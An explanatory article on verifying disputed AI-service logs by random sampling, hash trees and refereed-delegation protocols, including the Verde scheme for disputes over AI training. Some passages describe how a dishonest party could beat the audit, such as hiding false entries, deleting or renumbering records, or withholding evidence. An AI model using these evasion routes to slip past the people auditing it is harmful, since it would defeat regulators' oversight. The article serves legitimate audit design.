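# Auditing disputed records by sampling when each party submits its own logs

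## Two records, one auditor, and what counts as a correct verdict

Auditing disputed records by sampling is a way to settle disagreements between two parties who each kept their own log of the same events. For example, an AI company and its customer may count different numbers of billable calls, or an AI developer and a regulator may hold different lists of what a service answered. The auditor can seldom establish the truth about every event, so they check a limited number and infer a verdict from those.

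The method borrows from several fields. Statisticians know how much a random sample reveals about a long list. Since the late 1980s, complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are to solve or verify, have analysed competing provers, which are two informed parties who argue opposite sides before a verifier with few resources. Cryptographers have devised ways to show whether anyone altered a log after it was written. None of this work quite fits a dispute in which each party submits a log it wrote itself and wants to win, so much depends on which assumptions still hold there.

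### A running example

An AI service handles 1,000,000 requests in a quarter. Its operating conditions forbid it to answer any request in one category, but it answers 40 such requests.

The developer submits a record, or log, with one entry per request. Each entry is keyed by request number and marked if the service gave a banned answer. The developer's record has no marked entries. The regulator runs a gateway, a server through which every request and reply passes, and the gateway's record marks all 40. A third party holds a sealed copy of every exchange, and an expert who reads a copy can tell whether the answer was banned.

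The sealed copies are the truth source, a source outside the two submitted records that the auditor can use to check individual entries, though each check takes time. Opening every copy would take about 167,000 hours, assuming ten minutes each. The auditor therefore has a budget, which is a fixed number of checks, each comparing one entry with the truth source. The example is invented, and all calculations are the author's own.

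Such costs also arise outside regulation. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a researcher who must choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction can require synthesising and purifying the proteins, then imaging them with an electron microscope. The researcher wants to do this only once or twice and get the rest of the information from two advocates, each promoting one model.

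### The protocol in order

Before anyone submits a record, the parties have to agree on what they are arguing about. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. "The service gave no banned answer this quarter" can be, once someone has written down which answers are banned and which records count.

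Each party then submits its record in a form that it cannot later change undetected. The auditor compares the two records key by key. A computer can compare a million entries in seconds, so this step takes almost no effort compared with opening sealed copies. The disagreement set consists of the entries on which the two records differ, including those that only one record contains. In the example, it has 40 members, and it would have been the same if the developer had deleted those entries instead of leaving them unmarked.

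An empty disagreement set means that the parties have no dispute. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a protocol of this kind for two parties who disagree about the result of a long computation. The referee takes a short commitment from each party, stops if the two match, and otherwise leads the parties through a binary search. Matching records can still both be wrong, so an auditor who has to find out what happened, and not just settle the dispute, has reason to sample them anyway.

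Next, the auditor uses the budget to sample entries. The sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws them, may be the whole record or only the disagreement set, and the better choice depends on the claim. Finally, the auditor finds for the developer, finds for the regulator, or returns "not decided".

### What the verdict is about

An auditor might ask whether one entry is true, whose record is accurate, or whether some claim about the events is true. People confuse these questions because the answers usually agree in a small dispute, but they can differ.

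A bill for AI services can be false even when every entry on it is genuine. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) study calls to a language model that pass through a broker on the way to the provider. A broker with receipts for two calls can submit one receipt twice and drop the other. Both submitted receipts are genuine and the listed charges add up, but the customer pays twice for one call and the other is missing from the bill. The auditor in their design therefore also matches accepted calls to receipts one for one. An accurate record must match the truth source on every entry and leave nothing out.

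Accuracy and claims come apart as well. Suppose the developer makes one of these claims about the quarter:

| Claim | True or false | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No banned answer occurred | False | There were 40 |
| At most 30 occurred | False | There were 40 |
| The rate is below 1% | True | 40 in 1,000,000 is 0.004%; 1% would be 10,000 |

The developer's record is equally inaccurate in all three rows. If the rule in force is a 1% ceiling, a regulator who proves that the developer's log is false has not proved a breach of the ceiling, though the false log may itself be punishable. Conversely, if a software fault had caused the gateway to mark 41 exchanges, the regulator's record would be inaccurate, but the claim that no banned answer occurred would still be false.

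If the expert opens one of the 40 disputed copies and finds a banned answer, that finding alone refutes "none occurred". To refute "at most 30", the auditor needs 31 such findings or some reason to trust the regulator's record as a whole. The finding does not count against the 1% claim. An entry is material to a claim if its truth or falsity can change the verdict on that claim, so the same entry can be material to one claim and irrelevant to another.

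Zhao illustrates the same asymmetry with a constructed case in which a firm claims that a person had approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The mail gateway shows one such email leaving, and the approval log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no approval for it. That is enough to refute the claim. Another email has a matching approval and delivery in three separately written logs, but these records support the claim only for that email. To uphold the whole claim, the auditor needs evidence that the logs captured every such email in March and that a person had approved each one.

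### Completeness and soundness

The standard for a good protocol comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) gives the usual two conditions. With a single prover, completeness means that some prover can convince the verifier of any true statement with high probability, and soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability. With two competing provers, soundness means that if the statement is false, the opposing prover can get the verifier to reject it with high probability, whatever the first prover does.

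For the auditor, let the developer assert a claim and the regulator deny it.

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the developer follows the protocol, the developer wins with probability at least *c*, whatever the regulator does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and the regulator follows the protocol, the developer wins with probability at most *s*, whatever the developer does.

If the auditor must pick a winner, then whenever the developer's chance of winning is at most *s*, the regulator's is at least 1 − *s*. Completeness for the regulator means that it wins with at least this probability when it is right and follows the protocol. Soundness against one party is therefore completeness for the other, so a designer who proves both conditions for the developer has also proved both for the regulator.

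This symmetry weakens the guarantee. A verifier facing one prover has to resist a lie without help, whereas the two-party version relies on an honest opponent to help expose it. If both parties lie, neither condition guarantees anything.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, state the conditions for two AI models that argue before a human judge. The verifier may consult human judgement only a fixed number of times, *c* must exceed one half, *s* must be below one half, and the dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) requires the party who is right to win with probability at least 2/3. That would be a low standard for a regulator, but running such a protocol three times with fresh random choices and taking the majority verdict raises 2/3 to 20/27, about 74%. More repetitions can bring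 the probability as close to 1 as needed, but in an audit each one requires more checks.

The 40 answers have already happened and both records are fixed by the time of the draw, so only the auditor's choice of entries is left to chance. *Split Tallies* (2026), a scheme for auditing a changing ordered list with very little memory, likewise takes the probability over the auditor's randomness alone. A soundness error of 5% therefore means that however the developer arranged a false record beforehand, and however cleverly it argues, at most 5% of the auditor's possible draws (weighted by how likely each is) end in its favour. This bound does not depend on the auditor's opinion of the developer's character, and it does not mean that the developer is 95% likely to be honest.

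### The verdict "not decided"

Sometimes the correct verdict is that the evidence does not settle the matter. In Zhao's email case, the approval log for one hour disappeared during a storage migration. No surviving record shows an approval for an email that may belong to that hour, but somebody may well have approved it, so reporting a violation would be an error. Under Zhao's rule, the verdict is "undecidable" and the auditor must name the missing record. Du and colleagues treat a billing audit as incomplete if required evidence has not arrived by a deadline set in advance in the customer's signed policy.

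Allowing a "not decided" verdict breaks the symmetry above. The chances of the three verdicts add up to one, so holding the developer's chance of a false win to *s* leaves at least 1 − *s* for the regulator and "not decided" together, but doesn't guarantee the regulator any of it. An auditor who always answers "not decided" is perfectly sound, since false claims are never upheld, but useless, since true claims are never upheld either. A designer therefore has to prove completeness for each party separately.

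If the service keeps running until the regulator proves a breach, a verdict of "not decided" is as good as a win for a developer who expects to lose, which gives the developer a reason to mislay evidence or deliver it late. A default rule removes this incentive by deciding the point against whoever had to supply the missing evidence, but it also punishes an honest firm whose disk failed. Zhao poses as a discussion question who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant evidence. Theory does not settle this, since the answer depends on which wrong verdict does more harm.

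### Hashes, hash trees and signatures

Three cryptographic tools do most of the work of holding a party to its record.

A hash is a short string, often 256 bits, that a fixed public procedure computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A party that publishes the hash of its log has made a commitment to that log, because anyone who checks the log against the hash can detect a later change.

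A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the auditor verify one entry without handling the rest. The party hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. For 1,000,000 entries this takes 20 levels. To prove that request number 417,203 has a given entry in the committed log, the developer hands over that entry and 20 hashes, and the auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the committed one. In one protocol from *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the prover uses such a tree to commit to a long string of questions and answers, and the verifier then asks to see a few random positions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log built on such trees because anyone can then detect a later deletion or change.

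A digital signature ties a root to a person or firm. The signer computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A developer that has signed a root cannot plausibly disown it later. Signing also makes it risky for the developer to show different logs to different people. *VAMS* (2018), a design for auditing access to confidential data, treats two inconsistent signed roots as evidence against the log's operator.

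None of these tools ensures that an entry is true. The developer in the example can hash and sign a log that shows no banned answers, and every signature will verify. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging layer for AI-assisted work, states this limit. The layer attests to what somebody recorded and assumes that they recorded it honestly. In another episode of Zhao's case, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every cryptographic test, but the gateway shows four.

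### The assumptions

Even with these tools, the protocol's guarantees depend on four assumptions. Each can fail, and a party that shapes its record to win has a strong incentive to make one fail.

1. One of the two records is accurate. *Fides* (2020), a system for managing data on untrusted servers, relies on a version of this: the auditor collects every server's log and can pick out the correct and complete one provided that at least one server is correct. Canetti and colleagues assume that one prover follows the protocol, though they remark that the guarantees often seem to survive when both are strategic and want opposite things, and that one protocol of this family is in commercial use among such parties. Chen and colleagues think the assumption of a truthful party may be unrealistic for AI models, and they design single-prover protocols to avoid it. For records the assumption is stronger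 still than honesty. A scrupulous regulator whose gateway lost an hour of traffic has an inaccurate record.

2. A truth source exists. Robie and Yoon, in *CLARINET*, show what happens without one. A sender's log contains one message with a valid signature, and the receiver's log contains a different message with an invalid signature. Perhaps the receiver made up its entry. Perhaps the sender deliberately sent a badly signed message and logged something else. The two logs look identical in both cases, so no amount of study of them will identify the liar. The sealed copies in the running example fill this gap, provided that whoever sealed them did so faithfully.

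3. Both parties fix their records before the auditor draws the sample. A developer that could still edit its log after learning which entries the auditor will open would correct those and leave the others false.

4. The draw is random, and neither party can predict or steer it. Soundness counts the share of possible draws that catch a false record. If the developer knows in advance which draw is coming, it can put its false entries elsewhere, and the share no longer describes any risk that it runs.

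## How many entries a random check of one record needs

Suppose the auditor has only the developer's log, and nobody points out suspicious entries. The auditor draws *n* of the log's *N* entries at random without replacement, compares each with the truth source, and rejects the record if any is false. An accurate record always passes if the checks are correct. A record with *m* false entries passes only if the sample misses all of them, so the probability of this is the test's soundness error.

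### The chance of missing every false entry

The first entry drawn is true with probability (*N* − *m*)/*N*. If it is true, *N* − 1 entries remain and *N* − *m* − 1 of them are true, so the next draw misses with probability (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Continuing in this way for *n* draws and multiplying gives the exact answer:

P(miss) = (*N* − *m*)/*N* × (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *m* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

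With ten entries, two of them false, and three checks, this is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%.

If the auditor put each entry back before the next draw, every factor would equal 1 − *m*/*N* and the product would be (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*. This is a good approximation when the sample is a small part of the record, but it is slightly too high because each true entry the auditor removes makes the false ones a larger share of what is left. In the ten-entry case it gives 51%.

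The same chance can be worked out by following the false entries instead of the draws. The auditor leaves *N* − *n* entries unopened, and a miss means that all *m* false ones are among them. The chance of this is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m* when *m* is small compared with *N*. Setting it equal to β, the chance of a miss that the auditor is willing to accept, and solving for *n* gives the number of checks:

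*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*m*)), rounded up

This approximation also errs upwards, so an auditor who uses it checks a few entries too many and never too few.

### A fixed share or a fixed number of false entries

If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that *n* random checks find none of them is about 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. The length of the record barely affects this number unless the record is very short. An auditor needs 299 checks for either a million or a billion entries, and about 260 for 1,000.

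This result is easy to misapply. In the running example, the 40 false entries are only 0.004% of the record. The table shows how well 300 checks work as the number of false entries falls.

| False entries in 1,000,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 40 | 1.2% | about 72,000 |
| 10 | 0.3% | about 259,000 |
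| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 |

At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours and 72,000 take about 12,000 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one expert. If the service had handled ten million requests and still given 40 banned answers, the auditor would need about 720,000 checks. A fixed budget is therefore enough only when false entries make up a fixed share of the record, because a fixed number of them takes more checks to find as the record grows.

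If the 40 false entries are scattered at random, any 300 entries the auditor picks are equally likely to include at least one of them. Choosing entries another way helps only if something in the log sets the false ones apart. The auditor picks at random so that the chance of finding a false entry stays the same even when the developer has decided where to put them.

The claim determines which row of the table applies. A developer who wants to support "none occurred" has to hide all 40 banned answers, but one who wants to support "at most 30" can mark 30 honestly and hide only ten. Finding one hidden answer would still refute the second claim, since the developer has already admitted 30, but with only ten hidden, the auditor needs about 259,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

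These figures assume that the expert recognises every banned answer. If the expert recognised only 80% of them, each false entry would be less likely to be found, and the audit would need about 90,000 checks instead of 72,000.

### How nuclear inspectors and storage auditors use the formula

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material its inspectors should measure. The inspectors first sort the containers into groups with similar contents, and *N* is the number in one group. They set *m* to the smallest number of containers that someone would have to empty to collect a "goal amount" of material, which they calculate by dividing the goal amount by the average content of a container.

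IAEA (1982), a technical manual on statistics, gives the example of a uranium fuel plant where inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing a theft of 1,500 kg, the goal amount. One group has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each. A thief would have to empty 75 of them to take the goal amount, and the formula gives 470 checks. Another group has 47,760 containers of 5 kg each, so the thief would have to empty 300, and the inspectors need 475 checks. The sample size hardly changes, even though the second group has almost four times as many containers, because the thief would have to empty about 0.6% of the containers in either group. A small store of plutonium powder, with 360 containers of 0.375 kg each and a goal amount of 8 kg, needs 48 checks, or more than one container in eight.

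The manual assumes an opponent who plans around the inspection and falsifies as few containers as possible by emptying each one completely. The IAEA shows that the opponent gains nothing by taking a little from each group so that no single group has many false containers. If the opponent takes a third of the goal amount from one group, the inspectors miss the theft there with probability β^(1/3). The exponents across all the groups add up to one, so the chance of missing everything is again β. In three worked examples where the theft was spread this way, the overall chance of a miss was between 4.3% and 4.9%.

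The same reasoning applies if the auditor splits the developer's log by month. The number of checks is proportional to *N*, so the three monthly samples still add up to 72,000 checks, and the developer gains nothing by moving false entries between months.

In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr found that using the exact calculation instead of the approximation saves inspectors at most three checks in any case that matters for safeguards.

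Computer scientists apply the same arithmetic to outsourced storage. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a customer can get evidence that a server still has a large file. The customer computes a tag for each block before uploading the file. Later the customer names some random blocks, and the server has to return a short proof that it can compute only from those blocks and their tags. A longer article by the same team, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, shows that if the server has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, a challenge on 460 random blocks detects the corruption with a probability above 99%.

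Ateniese and colleagues distinguish two motives for cheating. A storage firm that wants to sell the same disk space twice has to delete a large part of the file, and a few hundred checks will catch it. Spot checks are of little use against a firm hiding an accident, because it may have lost only one block. To address this, they add redundant blocks before storage so that the customer can rebuild the file after a small loss. The firm then has to corrupt many blocks to cause damage the customer can't repair, which makes it easy to catch. In their tests, this reduced the chance of undetected damage from about one in a hundred to about one in ten billion.

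That remedy does not work for a disputed log. In the storage case, the customer has the true file and encodes it before the untrusted party receives it. In a dispute, the developer writes the log, so any redundancy the developer adds would protect false entries too.

### Detecting an error and estimating a rate

An auditor who finds no false entry in *n* random checks cannot rule out false entries, but can put an upper limit on their likely share of the record. If a share *p* of the entries is false, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is at least 5% when *p* is no more than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean checks, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the record is false.

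For a record of 1,000,000 entries, that limit is 10,000 false entries. This is good enough for a dispute over whether more than 1% of entries are false, but useless for checking a claim that none are, because the limit is 250 times the true number.

Estimating how many entries are false takes a much larger sample than finding one. Suppose the auditor wants an estimate of the number of hidden banned answers that is within ten of the true figure, 40, in 95% of draws. A standard calculation gives a required sample of about 600,000 entries, over eight times the number needed to find a single one. A small sample that happens to include a false entry also gives a poor estimate of the total. One hit in 300 checks suggests 3,333 false entries in the whole record, when the real number is 40.

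*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar kind of limit in AI evaluation for a different quantity, calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. With *k* labelled answers, the error of even the best estimate of miscalibration shrinks only in proportion to (*L*ε/*k*)^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor in the lower bound. Here ε is the model's error rate and *L* limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change from one confidence level to the next. As models improve, the estimation error falls more slowly than ε, so it becomes large compared with ε.

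Wang also finds that miscalibration about as large as ε can't be detected until *k* reaches roughly 1/ε. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, a model that gets about 16% wrong has a calibration floor of about 0.028, compared with an accuracy floor of 0.006. These theorems concern calibration at low error rates and do not give the number of checks needed to find false entries in a log.

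### Entries that are missing from the record

The example so far assumes that the developer left the 40 requests in its log but failed to mark them. If it deletes them instead, the log has 999,960 entries, all of them true, and the auditor could check every one without finding an error. A deleted entry is not in the sampling frame, so it cannot be selected, whatever the budget.

Financial auditors deal with this by testing in two directions. They trace entries in the books back to the invoices or delivery notes behind them, which reveals invented or altered entries. They also trace invoices and delivery notes to the books, which reveals omissions, but this second test needs a list that the audited firm did not write.

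In the running example, the third party's archive of sealed copies could provide that list. An auditor who draws 300 copies from the archive and looks for each in the developer's log has the same 1.2% chance as before of finding one of the 40 omitted requests. It is easier to compare the request numbers in the archive and the log, which doesn't require opening any copies. If the archive holds 1,000,000 copies and the log has 999,960 entries, 40 are missing, and the request numbers show which ones. A second party's record can be compared with the log in the same way. Without an outside list, the developer can renumber its requests so that omissions leave no gap.

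Nuclear inspectors face both problems. According to the IAEA, someone who removes declared material without changing the books makes the books false, and inspectors can find this only by measuring the containers. If the person adjusts the books to match the removal, there is no false entry to find. The loss then appears only in the overall balance, as material the plant cannot account for, and may be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

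Undeclared material does not appear in the books, so inspectors look for it by wiping surfaces with clean cloth and testing the dust for traces of uranium and plutonium. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, reports that the agency found all nuclear material in 72 countries to be in peaceful use. For another 60, where it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed, it concluded this only about declared material.

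### Totals that a few checks can certify

Many disputes are about a total, such as a bill, and some entries affect a total more than others. In *Certified Computation from Unreliable Datasets*, Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017) ask how many entries an auditor has to verify before relying on a figure computed from all of them. They require that, except with a small probability δ, either the figure is close to what the valid entries alone would give or the auditor finds an invalid entry.

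When a record is a sum of amounts that are never negative, the auditor draws each entry with probability proportional to its amount. If invalid entries make up more than a share ε of the total, each draw hits one with probability above ε, so *k* draws all miss with probability below (1 − ε)^*k*. About (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) draws are therefore enough to keep the probability of missing every invalid entry below δ, however many entries there are. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is again about 300 draws.

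Suppose the developer's log also lists a charge for each request, and 40 invented charges make up 2% of the bill. Checking 300 entries picked with equal probability gives a 1.2% chance of finding at least one invented charge, while picking them with probability proportional to the amount charged raises that chance to 99.8%.

Weighting by amount protects only against overstatement. An entry recorded as zero has no chance of selection, and the developer's log records every banned answer as zero. An auditor who applied the method to the developer's count of banned answers would have no entries to draw and would accept the total of zero. Gouleakis and colleagues compare the submitted total with the total of the valid submitted entries, because they regard the correct values of invalid entries as unobservable. This comparison does not cover amounts that a party understated or left out.

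An auditor can certify some other figures with similarly few checks. To certify the largest value in a record, the auditor verifies only the entry that contains it. An average needs two certified totals, one for the amounts and one for the number of entries. The result extends to harder problems, such as the length of the shortest tour through a set of reported locations, which also needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε. In each case, an entry can change the result only by a limited amount, and the auditor can calculate that limit in advance and check influential entries more often.

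If the auditor finds invalid entries, working out the correct total can take more work than certifying a total that was correct as submitted. The auditor can discard each invalid entry and start the certification again, or estimate the valid share of the total directly. Estimating it to a precision of ε requires verifying a number of valid entries proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for detecting invalid entries. For a precision of 1%, that is about a hundred times as many.

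Checking the claim that every entry is valid has no such shortcut. A single invalid entry makes the claim false, so a procedure that must catch any invalid entry with probability two thirds has to open each entry with at least that probability. It therefore opens at least two thirds of the record on average, or about 667,000 copies in the running example. No choice of weights reduces this number if any entry could be the invalid one. The auditor can open fewer only if someone who knows where the invalid entry is has a reason to point it out.

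## Settling a disagreement between two records with one check

In a dispute, if one party submits false entries, the other party knows where they are and wants the auditor to find them. In the running example, the two records differ on 40 entries, so the auditor knows where to look. If one of the records is accurate, checking any one of those entries shows which, whereas an auditor with only the developer's log needed about 72,000 checks.

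### The theorem and its proof

For each key *k*, let *A*(*k*) be the entry in the developer's record, *B*(*k*) the entry in the regulator's record, and *T*(*k*) what the truth source shows. *A*(*k*) or *B*(*k*) is "absent" if that record has no entry for *k*, and *T*(*k*) is "absent" if no request with key *k* took place.

*Theorem.* Suppose at least one of the two records is accurate and *A*(*k*) ≠ *B*(*k*) for some key *k*. Then exactly one of these values equals *T*(*k*), and the record with that value at *k* is the accurate one.

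*Proof.* At least one record is accurate, and an accurate record matches the truth source at every key, so at least one of *A*(*k*) and *B*(*k*) equals *T*(*k*). Since *A*(*k*) and *B*(*k*) differ, exactly one does. The record that does not match *T*(*k*) is not accurate, so the other record must be.

The proof doesn't involve chance, so the verdict has no probability of error. The length of the records and the number of differences don't matter. As long as both records are already fixed, the auditor can pick any entry in the disagreement set, or even let one of the parties pick it.

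Suppose request 417,203 is one of the 40 marked requests. The expert opens the sealed copy and finds a banned answer, so the developer's record is false and the regulator's is accurate. The auditor can now rely on the other 39 marks without opening those copies, so ten minutes of the expert's time is enough to refute both the claim that no banned answers occurred and the claim that at most 30 did.

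The proof uses the assumption that one record is accurate in two steps, first to show that one of the values matches the truth and then to conclude that the regulator's record is accurate because the developer's is false. Without the assumption, a mismatch with the truth source still proves that the developer's record is false, but the auditor knows nothing about the 39 unopened copies. If neither value matched the truth source, the auditor would learn that both records were wrong. But when both records contain the entry and it can only be marked or unmarked, one of two differing marks is always right, so the check may give no sign that the record that matched has errors elsewhere.

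The theorem also assumes that the check is correct. If the expert recognises only 80% of banned answers, a single check of a banned answer has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding in the developer's favour. Opening more of the disputed copies reduces this risk with little extra work. If the expert never marks a permitted answer as banned and the misses are independent, the chance of missing three banned answers in a row is 0.8%.

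### Why the auditor must be able to choose the entry

Canetti and colleagues use the same step when a researcher has to choose between two predictive models. Suppose the researcher wants a model whose error rate is at most η above that of the better one. Working alone, they need a number of experiments proportional to 1/η², or on the order of 10,000 if η is 1%. With two competing advocates, the researcher sends both the same test cases, and each reports the predictions and the true outcomes. If the reports differ anywhere, the researcher verifies one of the disputed values and takes all the others from the advocate who got it right.

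This works only if the researcher can choose which cases to verify. Canetti and colleagues prove that a researcher who can see true outcomes only for randomly drawn cases needs at least 1/η of them, even with two advocates. A dishonest advocate can claim that the worse model is perfect, and the researcher cannot refute this until they draw a case that the model gets wrong. Likewise, if the keeper of the archive of sealed copies released only random copies, the auditor would again need about 72,000 of them.

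### Matching records and more than two records

If the two records agree on every entry and one of them is accurate, both are, and the auditor has verified the records of a million requests without opening a single copy. But agreement alone doesn't show that either record is accurate. The records would also match if the regulator had copied the developer's log, or if both parties' logging software had the same fault.

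The theorem extends to any number of records as long as one of them is accurate. Each check of an entry on which two records differ eliminates at least one record, so five records need at most four checks. The auditor doesn't need an honest majority. If three firms submit the same false log and a fourth submits an accurate one, a majority vote would pick the false log, but one check of an entry on which the two versions differ eliminates all three false copies.

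### Finding a disagreement with hash trees

If each party has built a hash tree over its record, the auditor can find a disagreement without reading either record. This helps when the records are too large to compare entry by entry, or when a party may not want to hand over the full text of its customers' exchanges.

The auditor first compares the two roots. If they match, so do the records. If the roots differ, each party sends the two hashes directly below its root, and the auditor verifies that they combine to give the root. A party whose hashes fail this check has contradicted its own commitment and loses. If both parties pass, they must differ on at least one of the two hashes, because identical pairs would have produced identical roots. The auditor moves to a half where the hashes differ and repeats the procedure.

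In this example, two records of eight entries differ only in the sixth. The hashes covering entries 1 to 4 match, so the difference is somewhere in entries 5 to 8. The hashes covering entries 5 and 6 differ, but the hashes of entry 5 match, so the difference is in entry 6. This takes three comparisons after the root, because 2³ = 8. A record of 1,000,000 entries needs 20, one for each level of its tree. Each party sends 40 hashes of 32 bytes, so the auditor receives about 2.5 kilobytes in total before asking to see the disputed entry.

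An auditor who wants to find every disputed entry can follow each branch where the trees differ. For 40 disputed entries, this takes at most about 1,250 comparisons.

### Giving each key its own place in the tree

The search works only if the tree is ordered by key, so that a request's number determines its place. If each party instead lists its entries one after another and the developer leaves out request 3, the developer's third entry is request 4, and every later entry also moves up by one. The two trees then differ at every position from the third onwards.

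An auditor who follows these differences might end up at position 700,000, where the regulator's record has request 700,000 and the developer's has request 700,001. Both entries may be true, and if they are, opening either sealed copy won't settle the disagreement. The theorem requires a key on which the records differ, but the auditor has found only a position at which they differ.

Each request number needs its own slot in the tree, and a party with no entry for that number fills the slot with a standard "empty" value. Omitting request 3 then changes only that slot and the 20 hashes above it, so the search finds the omission. Sorting the entries by request number isn't enough, because an omission would still shift the later entries. Both parties also have to use the same number for the same request, so it must be one they can both see, such as a number the customer's software attaches when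 it sends the request.

### When each entry follows from the one before

In the running example, no entry depends on the one before it, so any disputed entry, such as the answer to request 417,203, works equally well for the check. In the log of a computation, each entry is a state of the program, meaning everything the program holds in memory after a given step, and each state follows from the previous one by a fixed rule. Anyone who has one state can compute the next, so the program serves as the truth source. But checking an arbitrary disputed state could mean redoing all the work that led up to it.

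The referee can avoid this by finding two consecutive states where the logs agree on the earlier one but differ on the later one. Such a pair must exist because both logs start from the same input and end with different results. The referee then recomputes the single step between the two states, and any party whose later state doesn't match the result made an error in that step. If one log is accurate, this check identifies it, by the same argument as before.

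Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a general protocol on this idea in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with little computing power gives the same task to several servers and gets the right answer if even one of them is honest. The team had already presented the main protocol in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), along with a prototype called Quin that handles ordinary Windows programs. They tested Quin on commercial cloud servers and judged it practical for both client and servers.

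van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, describe the search that Quin uses. If the computation has *n* steps, the client asks both servers to commit to their state after *n*/2 steps. If the states match, the client asks about step 3*n*/4, and if they differ, about step *n*/4. The client continues to halve the interval, always keeping a state on which the servers agree at one end and a state on which they differ at the other.

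For example, two logs of a 1,000,000-step computation might match up to step 300,000 and differ from then on. The client finds a difference at step 500,000, a match at 250,000, a difference at 375,000 and another at 312,500. It narrows the interval to one step in at most 20 rounds. If the logs had diverged, matched again and then diverged again, the search might not find the first divergence, but the referee can decide from any agreed state followed by a disputed one.

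A program's memory can be very large, so Quin's servers commit to each state with a hash tree over the memory. To recompute the disputed step, the client needs only the few memory cells that the step reads or writes, along with the hashes that prove they belong to the agreed state. The client's work therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of steps and the memory size.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also give a protocol that uses only one round of messages and whose guarantee does not depend on the strength of a hash function. It covers a narrower class of computations, roughly those that many processors can finish very quickly in parallel.

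### Computations over growing logs

Quin has to run the whole program again whenever the program's input changes. This is a problem for calculations over a growing log, such as the public list of Bitcoin transactions, which gains a new block about every ten minutes. Van den Hooff and colleagues therefore have servers record a history of function calls and their results instead of raw memory states. When new entries arrive, a server can reuse the parts of the history that the entries do not affect.

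The client settles a dispute between two servers by finding the first item where their histories differ and computing that item itself. Suppose one server's history is *a b c d e* and the other's is *a b x y z*. The client finds that the first two items match, the first four do not, and the first three do not, so the histories first differ at the third item. It computes the third item from the first two and finds that *c* is right.

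A single item can record the result of a lot of work, but the client doesn't have to repeat all of that work to check it. In one example, a function *G* doubles its input, passes the result to a function *H* that adds one, and doubles what *H* returns. To check the claim that *G*(5) is 22, the client takes *H*(10) = 11 from the part of the history on which the servers agree and doubles it, without running *H*.

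Reducing the client's work means more work for the servers. A server had to build about 365 gigabytes of supporting data for a snapshot of Bitcoin's history containing 30 million transactions in 14 gigabytes of blocks. It could then answer 4,000 queries a second and process each new block in seconds.

### Verde and disputes over AI training

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. A client who lacks the computing power to train a neural network hires two or more firms, called trainers, to do the same job. Each trainer returns a hash of the finished network. If the hashes differ, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, has to find out who is wrong.

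Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many steps. The state after a step consists of the weights and some running figures that the optimizer keeps to decide how to adjust them. This state can be many gigabytes. Hashing it takes about 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion weights and about 15 seconds for one with eight billion, which is too slow to do after every step.

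The trainers save and hash checkpoints (copies of the training state) only at intervals. In a dispute, both send the referee their lists of hashes, and the referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ. The trainers rerun that interval, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat the process with the referee until only one training step is left. Arun and colleagues use this method instead of binary search because sending up to a hundred hashes at once is quicker than exchanging messages over many rounds. With 100 checkpoints per round, the referee can search 1,000,000 training steps in three rounds instead of the 20 that binary search would need.

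Saving more checkpoints reduces the training a trainer must repeat in a dispute but takes more storage. With 20 checkpoints per round, the trainer repeats less than 6% of the training and, for the eight-billion-weight model, stores a few hundred gigabytes of weights. With 100 per round, it repeats less than 1.1% but stores a few terabytes.

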